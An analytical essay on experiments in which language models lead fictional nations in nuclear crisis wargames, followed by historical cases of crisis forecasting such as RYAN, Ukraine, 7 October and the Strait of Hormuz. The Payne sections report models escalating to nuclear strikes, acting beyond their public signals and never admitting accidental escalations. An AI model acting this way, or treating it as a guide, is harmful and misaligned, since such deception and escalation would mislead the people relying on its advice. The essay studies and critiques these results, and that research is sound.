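*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as leaders of fictional countries. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each country sent messages to the others and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that the details of their prompts probably affected the results. The simulations also had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have escalated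 less in the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a simulated crisis. The 214 experts formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that it had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews, and chose a response. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating the discussions of six-person teams.

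GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

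The models were worse at representing different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues described some simulated teams as pacifists and others as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to the teams' choices. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with each other. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting tool, because forecasters often want to know how a particular leader will differ from others. Even a perfect match with the experts would not have shown that the models could predict leaders in a real crisis, because the experts were only standing in for leaders in a game with no lives at risk.

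### Payne's nuclear tournament

The most widely reported experiment of this kind is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had the better nuclear arsenal and the other the larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

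Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal, which declared what it meant to do, and an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The program gave each option a value, but the models saw only the descriptions.

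| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return of all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, a demonstration and a threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from a single tactical strike to several |
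| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic nuclear attack |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne also built accidents into the games. When a side took a step at 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only that side knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

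The models behaved quite differently from each other. In the table, wins exclude the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
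| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low. Once its actions rose above 200 on the ladder, it went further than its signal most of the time. It often threatened a strategic attack but never launched one. Gemini was the least predictable, and it made the only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war (1,000 on the ladder), on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 also reached 1,000 twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action and an accident raised it.

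GPT-5.2 changed the most when there was a deadline. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the side with more territory won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played another model, and its median peak was 175. That median rose to 900 in games with a deadline. On the last turn of one game, it chose a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

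The other models also failed to forecast these switches. Overall, Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time. But in one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack and won the game. GPT-5.2's past restraint had become a poor guide to its behaviour as the deadline approached.

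No model chose any of the eight concessions. When models backed down, they only reduced the level of violence. Nuclear moves rarely made the opponent retreat. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at 125 or above.

### The meaning of the 95% figure

News reports often say that nuclear weapons featured in 95% of Payne's games, but they disagree about what the figure measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signals and threats, but then quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use". Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* also reports that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical use, which is close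 to the average of the three models' rates.

Payne uses 95%, or 20 of 21 games, for two different counts. In 20 games both sides made nuclear signals, and in 20 games at least one side reached 450 or above. The paper calls the second count "tactical use", but it includes the options at 850 and 950, which are threats, so it is not a count of games with nuclear explosions. Payne notes that three times a side threatened a strategic attack when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, nuclear strikes occurred in 17 of 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high. Some of those strikes may also have been accidents.

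Counting games rather than choices also makes rare choices look common. Each game had an average of about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, about 96% of games would include at least one such choice. A headline figure of "95% of games" could therefore come from models that stay below 450 in nine out of ten choices.

### Rewards, prompts and missing human players

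Payne's scoring favoured escalation. The side that took the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, although a real government would not gain territory just by threatening its enemy's cities. A lead of five points won the game outright, and a concession would usually lose territory. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the number of people killed did not affect the score. In one game that Claude played against itself, the side that was close to defeat threatened a strategic attack while the other made a lesser nuclear threat, and within two turns the side that had been losing won outright.

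Some of the prompts also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. One scenario warned that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios had deadlines, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 escalated in them. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the wording. If defeat on a fixed date means losing everything, a desperate gamble may also be the best available move. Real leaders face ultimatums too, but they have to live with the consequences after the deadline passes.

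Payne's main defence is that the models had the same rules and briefings yet behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself, for instance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. These differences are good evidence that the rules did not dictate every choice and that the models have different tendencies, but they are no evidence that any of the models chose as a president would.

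A control group of human experts playing the same game would do much to explain why the models reached 450 in most games. The likely cause would be the rules if the experts also did so, and the models if the experts rarely did. Payne's experiment had no human players, and the historical record cannot replace them, because no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war.

League and Dawson, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with their own AI players. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that country had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson suspect that the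 game's objectives cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). They point out that the published literature on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and much less with how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

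### Changes in wording, language and format

Later experiments in 2026 suggest that models do not simply favour nuclear war. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used. They varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

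Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found nearly the opposite with a different task. The model advised a fictional country on the last move of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, a nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and, according to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when its side was already certain to win.

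| Experiment | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Reached 450 or above in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |
| Touchent, in English | Launched in 100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But GPT-5.2's estimate of the chance of nuclear use could be almost any number, depending on the experiment. Objectives do not fully explain the results. In Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6's leaders also expected it to win, but in English it never launched when the two sides were level or its own side was ahead.

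The language used can also affect a model's decision to launch. When launching was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Touchent then told the model which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. A forecast of what a given government will do should not depend on which language is used.

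Models also give different answers to the same question. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found similar inconsistency in five older models that wrote recommendations in their own words. Their answers varied far more than differences in vocabulary or sentence structure could explain.

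A good forecasting tool can give different answers from run to run. If a leader really had a 20% chance of making a nuclear threat, a perfect simulation of that leader would make one in about a fifth of its runs. But nobody has shown that the models' frequencies, or the differences in them between countries, match those of real leaders. Across the eight models, the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the decision-maker was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine or just the way people write about North Korea, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare it with.

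Researchers have started to look for such comparisons. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares models' moves with a record of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is a sensible test of lower levels of escalation, but it cannot show how often leaders would use nuclear weapons, because no government has used one in war since August 1945. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation, so a model that reproduces a famous crisis correctly may only be recalling it. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

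### Exploring and forecasting

Most supporters of these simulations do not present them as forecasts. Payne argues that models could play thousands of games to test ideas about deterrence or alliances, if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they do not. Kahn and Schelling also advanced the field with invented examples, without data from nuclear wars. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the goal of similar simulations as exploration rather than prediction.

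Using simulations to explore what an opponent might do is easier than using them to forecast what it will do, because the simulated probabilities don't have to be right. Suppose a planning staff simulates a blockade 1,000 times, and in three runs the opponent responds by seizing an island that nobody on the staff had thought about. The staff can look at the map, confirm that the opponent has the ships to do it, and decide whether to defend the island. The simulation has been useful even if the real chance is nothing like three in a thousand.

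Keay ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Countries usually turned to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war in the region, before their survival was in danger. Nuclear use mostly stayed limited, and stalemates were more common than decisive victories. Keay reports that exercises with human players supported the finding about when countries first use nuclear weapons. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Keay had supplied the model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and its results may partly repeat that material.

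A biased model can also leave out possible outcomes. The models in Payne's games never made a concession, so a staff that relied on them would never have seen a crisis end in compromise, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Designers could start some runs with a concession already made, but they would first have to notice that compromise was missing. Running more games with the same models and rules might never reveal this.

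Panda and Reddie would keep people in the leaders' roles and use models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and sort through the notes afterwards. They argue that games between models provide data about models, and that treating them as a substitute for human wargames is a category error. League and Dawson reply that the behaviour of models is still worth studying in wargames, because teams of people and machines may make future decisions. Both positions are reasonable, and neither supports using a model's choices to predict a human leader's.

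### When a scenario looks like a forecast

Busy officials can easily read an exploratory simulation as a forecast. "The opponent used nuclear weapons in 200 of 1,000 runs" describes a model under one set of rules, but it sounds very much like "there is a 20% chance that the opponent will use nuclear weapons", which is a claim about a government.

Detail makes the confusion worse. People tend to find an event more likely once they have pictured it clearly, but each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. A language model can supply every step with a fluent explanation of the leader's motives, and Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of such reasoning. The attachés who faced ChatGPT in the role of Russia could come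 away with a strong impression of how Moscow thinks, although they had dealt with a model following its designers' instructions.

The greatest danger is that a government acts on the impression these simulations give. If its staff have watched an opponent use nuclear weapons in hundreds of simulated crises, they may recommend a higher alert level when a real crisis begins. If the opponent responded by raising its own alert level, the simulation would have helped cause the crisis it depicted.

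## Historical crises: what was foreseen and what was missed

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders received monthly computer assessments of whether the United States was becoming strong enough to attack them. Some historians think the fears behind these assessments brought the superpowers close to nuclear war in 1983, while others call this a myth. The episode is one of the few in which researchers can compare a forecast with both the outcome and the leaders' response. Later accounts of crises often confuse wrong forecasts with correct ones that leaders ignored or misused.

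### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

RYAN, an acronym of the Russian words for nuclear missile attack, combined a computer model with a worldwide search for signs of an American surprise strike. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the US government released in part in 2015, describes the model in detail. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began using the model in 1979, and about 200 staff updated its data. It held 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength, reportedly of the kinds that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. The program reduced these items to a single number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

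| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The KGB sent results once a month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. Nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that they found numbers from a computer especially credible.

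The score measured strength, not probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. KGB analysts linked the score to war by assuming that the United States might attack if it became far stronger than the Soviet Union. The model could not test that assumption, and the United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The model may have been quite good at measuring strength. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to assess world trends and concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. Ten years later the Soviet Union had lost, but the KGB had been wrong to treat its growing weakness as evidence of a coming attack.

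The search for signs of attack had a different problem. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the search to his officers in May 1981, and in February 1983 headquarters told its stations in NATO countries to watch continually. Officers were to look for lights burning late in government offices and unusual movements by important people. The London station had to track the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), by the historian Simon Miles, describes a later list of 292 indicators, which included full car parks at the White House and the evacuation of museum collections.

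Moscow demanded a report every two weeks, even from officers who had found nothing new. The board found that none of the London officers who reported on politics for RYAN believed an attack was near. The station still sent alarming reports about Western military preparations because headquarters wanted them. Two of the officers complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and thought the station's own reports might have contributed partly to the mistake.

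A simple calculation shows how far such reports could mislead headquarters. Suppose headquarters first puts the chance of an American attack at 1 in 1,000, and assumes that an alarming report is twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Each report then doubles the odds, and after ten reports, or about five months, the estimated chance is about 50%. But if the officers would have sent the same reports whatever the Americans were doing, the reports contain no information and the estimate should still be 1 in 1,000. With more officers or a faster computer, headquarters would only have reached the false estimate sooner.

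Fischer traces the method to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had received many detailed warnings but read them hopefully, assuming that Hitler would not attack without an ultimatum or fight on two fronts. He distrusted agents' reports and preferred indirect signs that an enemy could not fake. One of these was the price of mutton, because his head of military intelligence expected Germany to slaughter sheep for winter coats before invading. Hitler planned to win by autumn and made no preparations for winter, so this sign never appeared. RYAN's designers seem to have corrected Stalin's error by assuming the worst, but evidence was as unlikely to change their conclusion as it had been to change his.

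In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had declined to report a false missile alarm as an attack. During the exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

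Miles disagrees, drawing mainly on East German and Czechoslovak archives. He argues that RYAN was still a research project in 1983, because its list of indicators was not final until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German allies that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken". East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance. When the Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, it discussed only domestic matters.

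The two accounts may partly concern different things, because the board's scores come from the model of relative power, while much of Miles's evidence is about the system for combining signs of attack. The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, and found no sign that it was linked to military plans. The KGB's archives remain largely closed. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that a computer nearly started a war, though it gives good support to the idea that an order to find something can produce reports of it.

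In May and August 1984, American analysts told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this was wrong, and objected even more to how the analysts had settled on a single confident answer. It wanted them to set out several explanations, each with a probability and an estimate of the harm from wrongly rejecting it. For example, even a 20% chance that Soviet fear was real could have justified a small precaution, such as making NATO exercises less alarming. During Able Archer, the American officers in charge had noticed the Soviet alert but not responded to it. The board thought they had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had given them any guidance.

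### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

Unlike RYAN's designers, who had no past nuclear attacks to learn from, American intelligence officers in Afghanistan could learn from thousands of insurgent attacks. In 2019, as the number of officers shrank, a group of them began working with a Silicon Valley company on Raven Sentry, a system to warn of attacks on provincial and district centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr described it in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the US Army War College's journal.

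The system used unclassified data. It learned from records of past attacks and looked for similar conditions in the weather, the calendar, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images. Attacks were most likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon gave less than 30% of its full light and it was not raining. Some attacks happened in the same places and at the same time of year as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s.

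By October 2020 the system was about 70% accurate. The Economist explained in 2024 that this figure applied to the system's strongest warnings. When the system put the chance of an attack at 80% to 90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time. Its probabilities were therefore somewhat too high, which is easy to correct. More importantly, the 70% figure does not show how many attacks came without a strong warning, or how well a simple rule based on last year's attacks would have done. Spahr judged the system about as accurate as human analysts and much faster, an advantage for a headquarters that was losing its analysts.

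Insurgents need passable roads and dark nights, and they attack often enough to leave a pattern. They could have changed their habits if they had learned how the system worked, but the American withdrawal in August 2021 ended the experiment before anyone could find out.

In the summer of 2021, US intelligence agencies expected the Afghan government to hold out against the Taliban for months, according to North State Journal (2022), but Kabul fell on 15 August. Predictions of where insurgents will attack can't show whether an ally's soldiers will keep fighting.

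### The invasion of Ukraine

Six months later the same agencies correctly forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine. They warned allies and the public from late 2021. Their evidence was strong, since Russia could not hide an army of well over 100,000 men from satellites. In January 2022 Reuters reported that Russia had also moved blood supplies close to the border. Blood had been a useless indicator for the KGB in London, but it was informative here because stored blood lasts only a few weeks and an army on exercise needs very little. Russia therefore had much less reason to send it unless it expected casualties.

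French intelligence saw the same build-up and doubted that Russia would attack. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin had made the same calculation.

The Americans then made their own serious error in thinking that Russian forces would overrun Ukraine in a few weeks, as North State Journal reported. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had questioned Ukrainians' will to fight, and he admitted that this "was a bad assessment on my part", according to Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022). Outside experts were also wrong, and *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study from the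 American think tank CSIS, finds their certainty as remarkable as their error. However, some US intelligence analysts did not underestimate the Ukrainians, as The Intercept (2022) notes.

Moscow also misjudged Ukraine, with far more at stake. Researchers at RUSI, working with Ukrainian officers, reported in 2022 that the Russian plan allowed ten days for the invasion.

Within a year, analysts overestimated the Afghan army and underestimated the Ukrainian one, so raising or lowering every estimate would not have fixed the problem. Senators questioned the methods of U.S. intelligence agencies, and Lillis and Bertrand reported for CNN that the agencies had begun a broad review of how they assess foreign armies' fighting power. Renic objects that counts of tanks leave out the will to fight, and some of the relevant choices had not yet been made. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got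 wrong on Russia's invasion* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that weeks before the invasion, someone at a private briefing asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy was a Winston Churchill or an Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled Kabul. Zelenskyy himself may not have known how he would act with Russian troops in Kyiv's suburbs.

The failed forecast could also have helped cause the defeat it predicted, an example of performative prediction. A government that expects its partner to lose within weeks has little reason to send heavy weapons that take months to arrive, and the partner is more likely to lose without them.

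### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan for the 7 October 2023 attack more than a year in advance (Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman, *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago*, The New York Times, 2023). The roughly 40-page document, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall, set out how Hamas would fire a barrage of rockets, use drones to knock out cameras and automated guns along the Gaza border, and send gunmen across by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot.

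Israeli officers who read Hamas's attack plan thought that Hamas could not carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but considered the scenario imaginary. On 7 October Hamas and its allies followed much of the plan, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

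Israel's political and military leaders mostly believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in relative calm. Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out of two short conflicts between Israel and another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023. Anyone who believed this could explain away each new warning, treating the exercise as a show of strength and the written plan as an ambition for the distant future. The night before the attack, Israeli agencies noticed that dozens of phones in Gaza had switched to Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed this for hours, but the same thing had happened before without an attack, and they did not put the border on full alert.

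The analyst correctly forecast the kind of attack Hamas was preparing, but her superiors set her forecast aside. She did not forecast the date, and the plan did not give one. Israel could not have kept its reserves mobilised indefinitely, but it could have put more troops on the border and made sure its defences did not depend on the cameras and guns that the plan targeted.

An algorithm trained on the previous decade, which had many rockets and small raids but no mass assault, could have relied too heavily on precedent, as CIA analysts did over Cuba in 1962. It might have helped by comparing the July exercise with the captured plan, as the analyst did, but an officer would still have had to take the match seriously.

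### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. For two decades, American officials played wargames about a conflict with Iran. In *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, participants say they repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major attack by closing the strait. "Every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait," said Dennis Ross, an official in the Obama White House.

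Within days of the American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026, Iran was threatening tankers with boats, missiles and drones. The average number of ships using the Strait of Hormuz each day fell from 105.5 just before the war to 6.9 by 24 May.

President Trump's administration denies that the closure surprised it. Olivia Wales, a White House spokesperson, said that Trump knew Iran would try to stop shipping and had ordered the destruction of mines and more than 40 mine-laying vessels. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser and now a critic, also finds it impossible to believe that Trump was surprised, because the strait had been central to their discussions of Iran. He asks why the administration seemed so unprepared.

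According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some officials thought Iran would not close the strait because doing so would cut off its own oil exports. In June 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called a closure "economic suicide". Trump may also have expected the Iranian government to fall before it could close the strait, and his officials seem to have counted on allies to help reopen it. American planners had prepared mainly for mines, which would have stopped Iran's tankers too. Iran instead relied mostly on missiles and drones, which let it choose its targets, so its own oil kept moving until the United States imposed a blockade in April. American attacks on mine-layers may be one reason Iran used fewer mines than expected.

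Iran had backed down over the strait after a secret American warning in late 2011, and it did not close the strait when American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. A forecaster who treated those as the closest precedents would have given closure a low probability. But the 2026 attack killed Iran's supreme leader, and Trump called for the fall of the government. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run several of these wargames, thinks this is why Iran closed the strait. Its leaders had been unwilling to risk their survival over shipping, but after 28 February their survival was already at risk. The wargames had covered a major attack, so they were a better guide than the more recent but smaller confrontations.

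The experts' record was mixed in other respects. In *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, Ewers and Tabatabai (2026) credit them with expecting Iran to close the strait and with doubting that killing Iran's leaders would bring down its system of government. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) confirms that the government was still in place in late July. But most experts had expected Iran to close the strait only as a last resort, and had expected its allied militias to do more. They also thought Iran would spare Gulf states it saw as uninvolved, such as Oman, but it fired on all six Gulf Arab states on the first day. Pollack says that nothing Iran did surprised him, so either he forecast much better than his colleagues or he remembers his forecasts as better than they were.

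A president can accept a forecast and still judge that a war is worth the risk. But the administration also appears to have forecast that Iran's government would fall quickly and that allies would help reopen the strait, and both forecasts were wrong. The White House has not published its planning, so outsiders cannot tell whether Trump rejected the wargames' conclusion or accepted it and thought events would move too fast for it to matter.

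### Millennium Challenge 2002

An earlier wargame, Millennium Challenge 2002, is often cited as a forecast of the same war. It cost $250 million and set an American force (Blue) against an adversary resembling Iran (Red). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. According to Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026), a critical opinion article, he struck first with cruise missiles and swarms of explosive speedboats after Blue demanded his surrender. He sent orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lights, so Blue had few messages to intercept. The attack sank 16 simulated warships, including an aircraft carrier.

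The organisers put the ships back into the game. They then told Van Riper to switch on his air-defence radars so that Blue could target them, and forbade his troops to shoot down approaching aircraft. He stepped down and wrote a critique calling the result "preordained".

General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a reasonable case for refloating the fleet. He argued that thousands of participants should not sit idle for the rest of the exercise because they had lost on the first day. A second run can be useful if the first result stays on the record and the players can still act freely. The organisers declared the exercise a success, but they had restricted Red's choices, so the later rounds showed little about how a real opponent would fight.

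Just Security claims that Van Riper accurately predicted Iran's behaviour in 2026. The resemblance is strongest in command, because after their leaders died, Iranian units kept fighting on orders given in advance. But in the exercise Van Riper struck first and destroyed a fleet, while in 2026 the United States and Israel struck first and destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy before it could leave port. The exercise was a sound warning about decentralised forces and cheap weapons, but as a forecast of the 2026 war it was wrong about the opening battle.

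### A forecast made during the war

Most of these forecasts were reported by people who already knew the outcome. Timothy Clancy, a researcher at the University of Maryland, published his during the Iran war and later compared them with events. In *Competing Theater Strategies of Additive Complexity in the Iran War* (2026), he uses system dynamics, which represents a situation as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, Iranian missile attacks lead the United States to move aircraft from bombing Iran's security forces to intercepting missiles and hunting launchers, which reduces the attacks. Clancy drew the loop diagram within 36 hours of the first strikes, without running a computer simulation.

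On 1 March he posted five scenarios. He called the collapse of the Iranian government "very unlikely" and did not think Iran would force its opponents to withdraw. He rated an uprising that toppled or entangled the government "probable", a long campaign without an uprising "likely", and a sudden ceasefire with negotiations "most likely". The ceasefire came on 7 April. Choosing the right outcome out of five on the second day of a war is impressive, but his wording is too vague to score. If "probable" and "likely" each mean more than 50%, the probabilities of the last three scenarios add up to well over 100%.

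On 12 March Clancy forecast that a ceasefire would come no earlier than 9 to 12 April. He counts this as a miss of only two days. The miss was narrow, but the forecast set only an earliest date, so a ceasefire in December would have satisfied it just as well as one on 10 April.

Clancy also compared the curves in his ceasefire scenario with estimates of the munitions each side used. The last column gives his error relative to a naive forecast, so a figure below 1 means he did better.

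| Munitions used | Forecast | Observed | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the US and its allies against ground targets | 3,502 | 10,306 | 1.04 |
| By the US and its allies against air targets | 3,651 | 7,962 | 0.73 |
| By Iran | 4,383 | 5,886 | 1.00 |
| By Hezbollah | 3,004 | 1,268 | 1.22 |

Only one of the four series beat the baseline. Three of the four beat it in the scenario where the Iranian government collapsed, which did not happen. Clancy replies that this measure works poorly for wars that move through phases, and that he meant the curves as illustrations. His reply is fair, but it leaves the choice of scenario as his main success, and one success could be luck. He also scored his own forecasts, but anyone can check what he wrote in March, which gives him a great advantage over the wargame veterans.

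### Accurate forecasts that leaders set aside

These cases suggest that crisis behaviour can sometimes be predicted. American agencies foresaw the invasion of Ukraine, an Israeli analyst recognised the attack that Hamas was rehearsing, and wargame players expected Iran to close the strait. In each case, evidence reduced the secrecy Fearon described. Russia had to move an army in plain view, Hamas had written down its plan, and Iran had for years threatened to close the strait and had few better ways to hurt a much stronger enemy. Dates, methods and the will to fight were harder to foresee.

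These cases are just as much a problem for anyone who would rely on human judgement to correct a machine's mistakes. Stalin dismissed detailed warnings in 1941, Israeli commanders dismissed their own analyst, and American officials planned for a weaker Iranian response than their predecessors' wargames had suggested. In each case the accurate forecast conflicted with what the leaders already believed or wanted to do. They would have resisted a better algorithm's forecast just as much, and perhaps more, because a leader can question an analyst about her reasons but may get no useful answer from a model.

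### Hindsight and the choice of cases

People who know how a crisis ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in 1972 by asking students in Israel to estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When asked after the visits to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Someone who played a wargame in 2012 could easily make the same mistake when recalling what they had predicted about the Strait of Hormuz.

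Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose an intelligence agency receives 500 warnings of a major attack over 20 years, and five attacks take place, each after a warning. A historian who studies the five attacks will find an accurate warning before each one and may conclude that the leaders were careless. But 99% of the warnings were false, and a leader who acted on every warning would have mobilised the army about once every two weeks. To judge whether the leaders were careless, the historian would also need the 495 false warnings, which are often still secret or long forgotten.

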